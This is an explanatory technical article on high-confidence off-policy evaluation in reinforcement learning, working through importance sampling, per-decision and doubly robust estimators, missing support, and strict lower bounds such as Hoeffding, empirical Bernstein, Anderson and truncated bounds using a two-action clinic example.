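# High-confidence off-policy bounds: guaranteeing a policy's performance before it is run

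## What the guarantee says

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for judging a new decision rule without running it, using records that an older rule produced. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines learn to make sequences of decisions from the outcomes of earlier ones. They produce a lower bound, which is a number that the new rule's average performance will exceed, subject to an error rate that the user picks beforehand.

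Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives the example of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already treat it by some rule, and the hospital has records of what they did and how the patients fared. An analyst uses the records to propose a different rule. A trial would show whether the new rule is better, but it could harm the patients in the trial if the rule is worse. Thomas would call the new rule safe to use only if the records show, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) sets the same condition for any rule learned from hospital records.

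A robotics laboratory faces the problem when someone writes a new controller for a robot that can fall over, and a website faces it whenever an engineer wants to change which advertisements appear. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou and colleagues (2012) frame the website's question retrospectively, asking how the system would have performed if the other model had been in place while the data was collected.

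### The terms

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a doctor's policy for a given set of symptoms might be to prescribe one drug with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The logging policy, often called the behaviour policy, produced the records. The candidate policy, also called the evaluation policy or target policy, is the new one, whose performance the user wants to bound before it runs.

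One recorded run, such as one patient's course of treatment, is a trajectory: the situations, actions and rewards in order. A reward is a number that scores what happened after an action. The horizon, L, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, or the largest number allowed. Adding up the rewards gives the trajectory's return, which the methods rescale to lie between 0 and 1:

return = (total reward − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

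Rescaling can make large differences in return look small. Thomas uses a toy problem in which a marker moves around a four-by-four grid for at most 100 steps. Most steps give −1 point, one bad square gives −10, one good square gives 1, and reaching the far corner gives 10 and ends the run. A direct route takes six moves and totals 5 points, while 100 steps of wandering over ordinary squares total −100. Thomas sets the limits for rescaling at −1,000 and 109, which are deliberately loose because people may not know tighter ones in a real application. After rescaling, the direct route scores about 0.91 and the wandering one about 0.81. A difference of 0.01 in rescaled return can therefore be large in practice, and setting the limits carelessly makes every comparison harder.

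A policy's performance is its expected return, the average return over all the runs it could produce. The user sets a threshold, the lowest performance they will accept, which is often the performance of the current policy. They also set δ (delta), the error rate they will accept, for example 0.05.

### The statement itself

Write ρ for the candidate's true average return and B(D) for the lower bound that a method computes from the log D. The guarantee is

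Pr( ρ ≥ B(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ

or, the other way round, the computed bound exceeds the candidate's true average with probability at most δ. Everything turns on which of these quantities are random. Thomas treats δ, the candidate and the logging policy as fixed. The trajectories are random, since the same logging policy would have met other patients in another year, and the bound is therefore random too, because the method computes it from them.

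Suppose 1,000 hospitals with the same kind of patients follow the same logging policy, and each uses its own log to bound the same candidate at δ = 0.05. The candidate's true average is the same for every hospital, say 0.78, but the hospitals get different bounds, such as 0.71, 0.74 and 0.69. The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 50 of the 1,000 bounds will lie above 0.78.

The guarantee puts no limit on how far below 0.78 the others may lie. A method that ignored the log and always gave 0 as its bound would satisfy the inequality, since no return is negative. The guarantee alone is therefore easy to satisfy, and a good method must also produce bounds close to the true value for a given amount of data. The bound is also one-sided. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a safety certificate and distinguishes it from a symmetric standard error, which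 would also limit how good the candidate might be.

Thomas distinguishes strict bounds, which he calls exact, from approximate ones. A strict bound has an error rate of at most δ at every sample size, provided the stated assumptions hold. An approximate bound adds a further assumption, for instance that an average of many returns follows the normal distribution, and its error rate is then only roughly δ. But with the same data, it is usually much closer to the policy's true performance.

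### Three misreadings

A 95 per cent lower bound comes from a procedure that, over all the logs it might have received, gives a bound no higher than the policy's true average at least 95 per cent of the time. Suppose an executive asks a researcher for such a bound on a new policy, and the calculation gives 0.8. This does not mean that the policy's true average is 0.8 or better with probability 0.95, a misreading Thomas met when he presented the work. He explains that nothing random remains once the log has been collected. The true average and 0.8 are both fixed numbers, so the true average either is at least 0.8 or is not.

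Statisticians know the mistake well from ordinary confidence intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls it the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

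A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. A company computes a separate lower bound for each of 1,000 candidate policies at δ = 0.05, and 900 of them have a true average below the threshold. One of these bad candidates can pass only if its bound exceeds its true average, which happens with probability at most 0.05, so on average at most 45 of them pass. If 45 do, and half of the 100 good candidates also pass, then 45 of the 95 that pass are bad, even though every bound had the intended error rate. Calculating the probability that a particular policy is acceptable given its bound therefore requires knowing or assuming how common good candidates were to begin with. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains this need for a prior distribution in the general case.

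The bound covers only a policy's average return, though people also read it as a promise about the next run. Suppose two treatment policies both have a true average return of 0.8. Under one, every patient scores 0.8, while under the other, four in five patients recover fully and score 1, and one in five dies and scores 0. A lower bound of 0.78 is correct for both. A hospital that wants to avoid the deaths under the second policy has to bound something other than the average or penalize deaths more heavily in the reward.

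The remaining misreading comes from the reward, because the bound covers only what the reward measures. In online advertising, according to Bottou and colleagues, a rise in clicks per page usually benefits both the site and its advertisers, whereas a rise in revenue per page often benefits the site at the advertisers' expense. An engineer who uses revenue as the reward can therefore obtain a valid guarantee for a policy that drives advertisers away. Thomas quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Thomas knew of no remedy in the literature except adjusting the reward by trial and error.

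### Why an estimate is not enough

Methods that estimate a candidate policy's performance from another policy's log are older and simpler than the bounds, but their estimates can have high variance. The log contains the logging policy's choices, so these methods reweight it, counting a trajectory more heavily when the candidate would have been more likely than the logging policy to produce it. A few heavily weighted trajectories can then dominate the result. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that for this reason an estimate without a stated confidence does not justify putting a new policy into service.

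In a hypothetical example, two candidate policies each have an estimated performance of 0.80 from 1,000 trajectories, and the threshold is 0.75. Candidate A resembles the logging policy, and its reweighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.4. Candidate B often prefers actions that the logging policy seldom took, and its reweighted returns have a standard deviation of 4. The textbook large-sample formula subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate to get an approximate 95 per cent lower bound. The bound is 0.78 for A and 0.59 for B, so only A's is above the threshold.

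Bottou and colleagues split their confidence interval into two parts to show what causes the uncertainty. One part reflects the limited number of records, and more logging of the same kind will shrink it. The other reflects actions that the logging policy hardly ever tried. If that part is wide, the practical course is to make the logging policy explore more of what the candidate would do.

### Using the bound in either direction

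The user can also fix the threshold instead of δ and calculate the confidence, which is 1 minus the smallest δ at which the bound still reaches the threshold. For a threshold of 0.75, the same formula gives a confidence above 99.9 per cent for candidate A and about 65 per cent for candidate B. Thomas and colleagues give an explicit formula for doing this with their own bound, which avoids searching for δ by trial. The caution about the executive applies here too, so 65 per cent is not the probability that B is acceptable.

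Fixing δ suits an organisation with a settled standard of proof. The reverse calculation, which finds the confidence for a given performance threshold, is more useful when several people with different tolerances for risk must agree on a decision. For this, Thomas proposes the risk quantification plot, a graph of the confidence for every possible threshold. In his simulation of an advertising site, the current policy earned about 0.00432 clicks per visit, and the 95 per cent lower bound for the candidate, calculated from 100,000 trajectories, was 0.00447. The plot also shows how quickly the confidence falls as the required improvement grows. But the bounds on it do not all hold simultaneously at the stated confidence, so if someone studies the curve and then chooses the most attractive point, the error rate given for that point is no longer guaranteed.

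### Where the problem came from

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used importance sampling, a statistical method for reweighting samples, to evaluate one policy from sequences of decisions logged under another. They did this for efficiency, because a machine can follow only one policy at a time but can learn about many from the same experience. They proved that several such estimates converge on the right answer as the data grow, and compared the estimates on 100 randomly built decision problems. They did not bound the error of any one estimate.

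Thomas and colleagues named high-confidence off-policy evaluation in 2015. They considered evaluation from logs efficiently solved when each situation calls for a single decision, but still open for sequences of decisions. They claimed to be first, though Thomas lists two earlier attempts in his dissertation. In 2007, Mannor and colleagues bounded the bias and variance of estimates from a learned model of the environment, but their bounds depend on quantities the user does not know. Bottou and colleagues computed confidence intervals for reweighted advertising logs with a method that Thomas calls quite similar to his own. They set aside records whose weights exceeded a limit, and they chose the limit by looking at the data, which they admit the theory does not allow. The resulting intervals were approximate. The 2015 work added a strict bound that works on long sequences of decisions and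 on logs from several policies at once.

Engineers still use that bound. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a paper on controlling buses that may leave their fixed route, uses it to generate labels for training a neural network. But research on estimates has far outpaced research on bounds, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped".

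### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. First, the log must give the probability with which the logging policy chose each recorded action, because a trajectory's importance weight is the probability of its actions under the candidate policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. Second, rewards must have known limits so that returns can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Third, the trajectories must be independent, so that one patient's treatment does not affect the next patient's outcome, for example. They may come from several logging policies if each trajectory is labeled with the policy that produced it. Fourth, the environment must stay the same between the logging and the candidate's first use. Thomas gives two examples of how it might change. A robot may wear out, so that the old records no longer describe it, or bacteria may become resistant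 to a drug that was effective in the records, and the bound is then too optimistic. He adds that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since past data can guide a decision only if the future resembles the past.

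## Reweighting logged outcomes to estimate an untried policy

Most high-confidence bounds start from importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by the trajectory's importance weight. The average of these reweighted returns estimates how the candidate policy would have performed.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a clinic makes one decision for each patient, between actions A and B. Action A succeeds for 50 per cent of patients and action B for 70 per cent. The return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The logging policy picks B with probability 0.1, and the candidate picks it with probability 0.9. The clinic does not know the success rates, but anyone who did could calculate the true average returns:

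logging policy: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52

candidate policy: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68

The plain average of the logged returns will be close to 0.52, because most patients in the log received A. The candidate would choose B nine times as often as the logging policy did, so a patient who received B gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A patient who received A gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. In a typical log of 1,000 patients, 900 receive A, with 450 successes, and 100 receive B, with 70 successes. The estimate is then

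(450 × 1/9 + 70 × 9) / 1,000 = 0.68

Other logs of the same size will give other estimates, mainly because the number of successes with B varies. Ten more of them would raise the estimate by 0.09, while ten more successes with A would raise it by only about 0.001. A single reweighted return has four possible outcomes:

| What happened to the patient | Probability in the log | Reweighted return |
|---|---|---|
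| A, failure | 0.45 | 0 |
| A, success | 0.45 | 1/9 |
| B, failure | 0.03 | 0 |
| B, success | 0.07 | 9 |

The variance of one reweighted return is 0.45 × (1/9)² + 0.07 × 9² − 0.68², or about 5.2. If the clinic ran the candidate policy, the variance of one return would be 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.22, so reweighting multiplies the variance by about 24. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.072 for the reweighted estimate and 0.015 for a trial of the candidate policy.

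### Why the average is right

With more than one decision, the weight is a product. The probability that a policy produces a particular trajectory is

Pr(s₁) × policy(a₁ | s₁) × Pr(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × policy(a₂ | s₂) × Pr(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

where s, a and r are the situation, action and reward at each step. Only the factors marked "policy" depend on who is making the decisions. The others describe the environment, such as which patients arrive and how they respond to treatment, and they are the same under both policies. They therefore cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the candidate by its probability under the logging policy. What remains is the importance weight:

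w = [candidate(a₁ | s₁) / logging(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [candidate(a_L | s_L) / logging(a_L | s_L)]

The analyst can calculate this without knowing anything about how the disease progresses. Thomas and colleagues add that the calculation still works when the decision-maker sees only part of the situation, as long as the policies choose actions from the current observation alone.

To see why the average is right, write G for a trajectory's return and add up over all the trajectories that the logging policy can produce:

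expected value of w × G = Σ Pr(trajectory | logging) × [Pr(trajectory | candidate) / Pr(trajectory | logging)] × G = Σ Pr(trajectory | candidate) × G

The last sum is the candidate's true average return if it includes every trajectory the candidate could produce. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true value at every sample size.

### The long upper tail

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in almost every log. Suppose the clinic has only ten patients on record. With probability 0.48 the log contains no success with B, and the estimate is at most 0.11. With probability 0.36 it contains exactly one, and the estimate is between 0.9 and 1. With probability 0.15 it contains two or more, and the estimate is at least 1.8, although no policy can have an average return above 1. The estimates average 0.68 over many logs, but no log of ten patients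 gives one near that value.

Thomas and colleagues show how much more extreme this becomes over a sequence of decisions. They used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each trajectory had 20 steps, and the candidate policy was modestly better than a mediocre logging policy. Across 100,000 simulated trajectories, the reweighted return averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

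This limit comes from searching for the situation and action with the highest ratio of candidate probability to logging probability, then supposing that this pair came up at all 20 steps and led to a return of 1. A ratio of only about 3 at each step is enough to produce a limit of 2.5 billion, so the two policies need not differ greatly on any single decision.

Values near the limit must be extremely rare. Reweighted returns are never negative and their expected value is at most 1, so the probability that one reaches k is at most 1/k. A value above a billion would occur less than once in a billion trajectories on average. But a single trajectory at the limit would add about 25,000 to the average of a log of 100,000 trajectories, while the largest observed added 0.003. The textbook inequalities for averages depend on the largest possible value even if it never appears, so they are nearly useless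 here. Thomas and colleagues' strict bound avoids this problem by truncating large values.

### Actions the log never contains

The proof that the average is right assumes support, which means that the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate can take. Systems in use often don't meet this condition. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives the example of a recommender with a large catalogue of films or music, where only a small percentage of the items may have any chance of being shown under the logging policy. A logging policy that always takes the same action in a given situation provides no support for any other action there.

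If the clinic had always chosen A, every patient would have a weight of 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, and the expected estimate for the candidate would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, when the truth is 0.68. The missing 0.63 is action B's contribution to the candidate's performance, 0.9 × 0.7, and a larger log would not reduce this error. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in any problem with a single decision, the estimate counts every action the logging policy never takes as if its reward were zero.

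This error does not invalidate a lower bound on a non-negative return. Thomas and colleagues prove that, over any number of decisions, missing support can only reduce the expected value of the reweighted return, so a high-confidence lower bound on that expected value is also one on the candidate's true performance. The clinic would get a valid bound of at most about 0.05, but it would probably reject a good candidate and lose the benefit of the better treatment.

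The protection depends on zero being the worst possible score. Suppose the clinic records 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and looks for an upper limit on the candidate's failure rate. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32. With only A in the log, the expected estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because B's missing outcomes contribute zero, as if B never failed. With a large log, the computed upper limit will be only slightly above 0.05, and the clinic will believe that the candidate fails about one patient in twenty when it fails nearly one in three.

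Negative rewards cause the same problem. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy has a true average of −0.1, and a bad one has −0.7. If the bad policy gives a total probability of 0.6 or more to actions that were never logged, a learning algorithm may choose it even with unlimited data. For instance, if those actions total 0.6 in probability and all earn −1, counting them as 0 raises the bad policy's estimate from −0.7 to −0.1, the same as the good policy's average.

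The remedy is to turn the cost into a non-negative reward before reweighting. If the clinic defines reward as 1 − cost, the estimated average reward is 0.05. A lower bound of, say, 0.04 on the reward gives an upper bound of 0.96 on the cost, which is valid but useless in practice. Estimating the cost first and then subtracting it from 1 would instead give a reward of 0.95, which is far too high.

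The average weight in the log is a partial check for full support. With full support, the expected weight is 1. Without it, the expected weight falls by the probability that the candidate gives to actions the logging policy never takes. In the clinic that always chose A, every weight is 0.1, so the missing probability is 0.9. The check is less reliable over long sequences, where the average can also be low because the rare large weights happened not to appear in the log.

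Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of handling unlogged actions when learning a new policy. The first is to forbid them, but this requires evaluating the logging policy every time the new one runs, and the new policy can never choose an unlogged action even if it is the best one. The second is to fill in the missing rewards from a model, which adds the model's errors. The third is to consider only policies that seldom choose unlogged actions, which was particularly effective in their experiments.

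### Weighting each reward separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the whole weight, so decisions taken late in a trajectory change how much its early rewards count. Precup and colleagues argue that the weight on a reward should depend only on what happened before it. Their per-decision estimator replaces w × G with

w₁r₁ + w₁w₂r₂ + … + w₁w₂…w_L r_L

where w₁, w₂ and so on are now the ratios for the individual decisions. They prove that this estimate is also unbiased. Whatever has happened so far, the next ratio has an expected value of 1 under the logging policy if there is full support, so leaving out the ratios that come after a reward does not change the expected value of its term.

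Suppose the clinic also made a second decision, with the same two actions and probabilities but no effect on the outcome. The whole-trajectory weight of a patient who succeeded with B would then be 81 if the second action were also B, and 1 if it were A. The variance of the reweighted return would rise from 5.2 to about 46. With per-decision weights, it would stay at 5.2.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example with a log of twelve trajectories. In each, an operator decides four times whether to keep or replace an engine. The logging policy chooses at random with equal probabilities, while the candidate always keeps a low-mileage engine and always replaces a high-mileage one, so each ratio of the candidate's probability to the logging policy's is either 2 or 0. In eleven trajectories, the logging policy took at least one action the candidate would not take, so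 their whole-trajectory weights are 0. The remaining trajectory has a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and alone determines the estimate of 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. Per-decision weighting also uses the first reward from four other trajectories and gives an estimate of 1.84.

If individual rewards can be negative, the analyst using the per-decision form has to subtract from each reward its own lowest possible value. If the analyst only shifts the total return so that its minimum is 0, the reweighted sum can still be negative, and the protection against missing support no longer holds.

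### Dividing by the weights

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

(w₁G₁ + … + w_nG_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

Here each w is the whole weight of one trajectory. As Precup and colleagues explain, an unlikely event with a very large weight also enlarges the denominator, which reduces its effect. Suppose that by chance 110 of the clinic's 1,000 patients receive B instead of 100, and the success rates in the log are exactly 70 and 50 per cent. The ordinary estimate rises from 0.68 to 0.74, but the weighted estimate is still 0.68. In large logs, the variance per record is about 1.7 for the weighted estimate, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary one. The weighted estimate can never be above 1 because it is a weighted average of returns that actually occurred.

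This estimate is biased. With only one patient in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return. Its expected value is therefore 0.52, the logging policy's average. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value. In small samples, though, it can be dangerously high. If we swap the success rates, so that A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, the candidate's true average is 0.52, but the one-patient estimate has an expected value of 0.68.

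Self-normalising also removes the protection against missing support. In the clinic that always chose A, all the weights are equal and the estimate is about 0.5, A's own success rate, however well B would have done. If B succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the candidate's true average would be 0.23. When no trajectory in the log has a positive weight, the formula divides by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that this happened in 21 of 40 simulated logs when the engine problem had ten decisions instead of four.

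The two ideas can be combined, but each step needs its own denominator, as in Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The original version from Precup and colleagues divides by the sum of the weights over all steps. For undiscounted trajectories of fixed length, that estimate converges to the average reward per decision, not the return.

### Adding a model of the rewards

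Jiang and Li's main subject is the doubly robust estimator, which uses a model to predict rewards and importance weights to correct the model's mistakes. For a single decision, the score for one record is

V̂(s) + w × (r − R̂(s, a))

R̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the reward for action a in situation s. V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over actions drawn from the candidate policy. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error r − R̂, which is usually smaller than the reward.

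Suppose the clinic has a very poor model, which predicts a success rate of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The estimate of the candidate's value from the model alone is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The expected correction is 0.1 × 9 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.45 from patients who received B and 0.9 × 1/9 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.04 from patients who received A. The total is 0.68, as it would be for any other model.

A better model reduces the variance without changing the expected value. In this example, the variance is about 1.7 with perfectly accurate predictions and about 3.6 with the very poor ones, still below the 5.2 of ordinary importance sampling. A bad model can also raise the variance above that of ordinary importance sampling, for instance if it confidently predicts success with a treatment that nearly always fails. Even a perfect model leaves a variance of about 1.7, because a patient's success with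 B depends partly on chance, and the weight of 9 magnifies that chance variation. Jiang and Li prove that, in general, the model removes only the variance that comes from the logging policy's random choice of actions, while the variance from chance in the rewards and in what happens next remains.

For a sequence of decisions they apply the same correction backwards from the last step:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

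Here w_t is the ratio for decision t, and Q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward from that decision onward under the candidate. V̂ is again the average of the predictions over the candidate's actions. D is 0 after the last decision, and D₁ is the score for the whole trajectory. If Q̂ is 0 everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

The estimate is unbiased only if the model is fitted to different data from the trajectories it corrects. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log at random, then fitting the model on one part and computing the estimate on the other. The candidate policy must not depend on the second part either, which is also a condition of ordinary importance sampling. The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the analyst also has to estimate the logging probabilities, the estimate is right with a large enough log if either the reward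 model or the model of the logging policy is right.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares the estimators on a simulated programme of home visits to families, with 2,000 logged trajectories of 16 decisions each. Over 500 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.55 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.60 for the per-decision form, 0.46 for the step-by-step weighted form and 0.37 for the doubly robust estimator. In a separate test with 500 trajectories, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was 0.76 with a correct model and 0.78 with a wrong one, compared with 1.14 for the per-decision form. The results come from a single simulated environment, but the ranking agrees with the theory.

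*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) also self-normalises the weights inside the doubly robust formula, which adds a little bias but lowers the variance. In the home-visit simulation, this made little difference with 16 decisions, but with 64 decisions and 500 trajectories it reduced the error relative to the true value from 1.24 to 0.21.

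### Which estimates can feed a strict bound

Thomas and colleagues' strict bound takes one independent score from each trajectory. The scores must never be negative, and their expected value must be no higher than the candidate policy's true performance. The table compares the estimators on these requirements, using numbers from the clinic.

| Estimator | Bias with full support | Variance per record | Expected estimate if B is never logged (truth 0.68) | Can it feed the strict bound directly? |
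|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | None | 5.2 | 0.05 | Yes, with non-negative returns |
| Per-decision | None | 5.2 (one decision) | 0.05 | Yes, with non-negative rewards at every step |
| Weighted | Shrinks as the log grows | About 1.7 in large logs | 0.5 | No |
| Doubly robust | None | About 1.7 with an accurate model | 0.05 + 0.9 × the model's prediction for B | No, because scores can be negative |

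Thomas and colleagues used ordinary importance sampling because it is simple, and noted that the per-decision form could replace it. The weighted estimator does not work for guaranteed bounds because its trajectory scores share a denominator, and so are not independent, and because it can be biased upward. It is better suited to approximate bounds.

The doubly robust estimator produces independent, unbiased scores, and Jiang and Li point out that standard inequalities for averages apply to them. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the number of records and the range of possible scores. In the clinic, however, even a perfect model doesn't tighten Hoeffding's bound. Ordinary reweighted returns run from 0 to 9, and doubly robust scores with a perfect model run from about −5.6 to 3.4, a range of the same width. The model can help only if the inequality also accounts for the variance.

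Negative scores also complicate truncation. Reducing the largest scores can only lower the expected value, which is safe for a lower bound, but raising the most negative ones would increase it. The analyst can add a constant to make every score non-negative, which is easy when the lowest possible score is −5.6. But over many decisions, the lowest possible score can be as extreme as the highest, and the constant would be too large for a useful bound. Jiang and Li found strict intervals too pessimistic in practice and used normal approximations in their experiments.

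## A strict lower bound from truncated returns

The analyst subtracts a margin from the average of the reweighted returns to get a strict lower bound. The margin comes from a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of independent random numbers is likely to fall from its expected value. Such theorems hold at every sample size and assume little about the numbers, often only that they lie between known limits.

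A lower bound can fail when the logged results are unusually good by chance. Each success with B counts 9, so the clinic's log might contain enough of them to push the average well above 0.68. The margin has to be large enough to cover all but a fraction δ of such logs.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963. Write X̄ for the average of n reweighted returns and b for the largest value that one of them could take. The smallest possible value is 0. The bound is

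X̄ − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Apart from n and δ, the margin depends only on the range b. In the clinic b is 9, so with 1,000 records and δ = 0.05 the margin is 9 × 0.0387, or about 0.35. If the average in the log equals its true value of 0.68, the bound is 0.33. This is below the threshold of 0.52, the current policy's performance, so the clinic would reject a candidate that is much better. The clinic would need about 4,700 records to accept the candidate.

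For a single decision, b is easy to find. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) divides the largest possible reward by the smallest probability that the logging policy gives to any action. For the clinic this gives 1 / 0.1 = 10, slightly above the exact figure of 9 because it allows for a candidate that always chooses B. The calculation needs a known floor on the logging policy's probabilities, since the smallest probability in the log may be too high.

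Over many decisions b becomes enormous, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion. A cleverer formula could not rescue the method if it still used only the average. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, give the best strict lower bound that depends on the average alone, for numbers that cannot be negative but have no upper limit. For logs of 5 to 10,000 records and δ up to 0.3, it is

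(X₁ + … + X_n) × (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n))

At δ = 0.05 this is about 5 per cent of the average, however many records there are. The bound can't be higher because a policy's reweighted returns might all be 0 except for about one in 19,500, which is 680. The policy's true average is then about 0.035, but a log of 1,000 records has a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one 680, which makes the log's average at least 0.68. An analyst who knows only that the log's average is 0.68 can't exclude this policy at δ = 0.05, so the bound can be no higher than 0.035.

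The same formula applies when the values have an upper limit, as long as the values in the log add up to less than that limit. The mountain-car problem meets this condition, since the average reweighted return was 0.191 and the largest possible one was over a billion. With 10,000 trajectories, no strict bound computed from the average alone could be higher than about 0.01, so a useful bound needs more information from the log.

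### The empirical Bernstein bound

The variance is an obvious candidate. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for the most spread-out distribution possible, in which half the values are 0 and half are b. For the clinic, that distribution would have a variance of about 20, while the actual variance is 5.2. Bennett's inequality, also from the 1960s, takes the variance into account and gives the bound

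X̄ − √( 2 × variance × ln(1/δ) / n ) − b × ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The range still appears in the bound, but it is now divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as the log grows. If the clinic knew that the variance was 5.2, its bound would be 0.49.

In practice nobody knows the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V, which the analyst calculates from the log:

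X̄ − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Their proof splits the permitted error probability δ equally between the chance that Bennett's inequality fails and the chance that the sample variance is much too low, so the logarithm uses δ/2 instead of δ. For values between 0 and 1, they prove that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than √(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1)) with probability at most δ/2. Putting this allowance into Bennett's formula adds a term with a coefficient of 2, which combines with the existing coefficient of 1/3 to give the 7/3.

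With 1,000 records, and with the sample mean and variance equal to their true values, the clinic's variance term is 0.20 and its range term is 0.08. The bound is 0.41, which is better than Hoeffding's 0.33 but still below the threshold. The clinic would accept the candidate at about 2,400 records, half as many as Hoeffding's bound requires. Having to estimate the variance lowers the bound at 1,000 records from 0.49, the value from Bennett's inequality, to 0.41.

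### Anderson's bound

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) describes a different approach, which Anderson proposed in 1969. He drew a band around the sample's distribution function, the curve that shows what fraction of the values lies at or below each point. With high probability, the true curve lies entirely within the band. The lower bound is the smallest mean that any curve inside the band can have.

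To calculate it, sort the reweighted returns from smallest to largest as z₁, …, z_n, and set z₀ = 0. In the version that Thomas and colleagues use, the band extends a distance ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) on either side of the sample's curve, and the bound is

z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min(1, i/n + ε), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

This amounts to setting the largest values, a fraction ε of the sample, to zero and then averaging. With 1,000 records, ε is 0.043, so the clinic would set the scores of 43 of its 70 successful B patients to zero. The remaining values average 0.29.

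Anderson's bound depends on the largest value observed, so the largest possible value b does not appear in the formula. But the band has to hold along the whole curve, which makes it wider than necessary when the range is small.

Here are the three bounds for the clinic at different log sizes, again with every frequency in the log at its true value:

| Records | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Anderson |
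|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.42 | −0.72 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) ranks the three bounds by how much of the sample's information they use: Hoeffding's uses the mean, Maurer and Pontil's uses the mean and variance, and Anderson's uses the whole distribution. But using more information does not always give a higher bound. Thomas and colleagues found that Anderson's bound tends to be looser than Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound when the values have no long tail. Phan and colleagues, who were interested in small samples, report that Anderson's is usually much tighter unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough. In the clinic example, Anderson's bound is the higher of the two at 100 records and the lower at 1,000.

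Phan and colleagues also report that Anderson's bound is never worse than Hoeffding's at error rates up to 0.5. It is worse in the table because the table uses ln(2/δ), which covers both edges of the band. A lower bound needs only one edge, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ). This raises the clinic's Anderson bound at 1,000 records from 0.29 to 0.33, the same as Hoeffding's.

### Capping the largest values

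Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound that uses the variance, as Maurer and Pontil's does, but is unaffected by huge values that almost never occur. They obtained it by changing the data before applying the inequality. The analyst fixes a cap c and replaces every reweighted return X with

Y = min(X, c)

A reweighted return of 316 becomes 100 under a cap of 100, and one of 0.5 stays as it is. Since Y is never larger than X, its expected value cannot be larger either. The expected value of X is at most the candidate's true performance ρ, so

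expected value of Y ≤ expected value of X ≤ ρ

Any number that is below the expected value of Y is therefore also below ρ. The capped values lie between 0 and c by construction, so the analyst can apply the empirical Bernstein bound to them with c as the range, whatever the largest possible reweighted return was. The result is

Ȳ − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V × ln(2/δ) / n )

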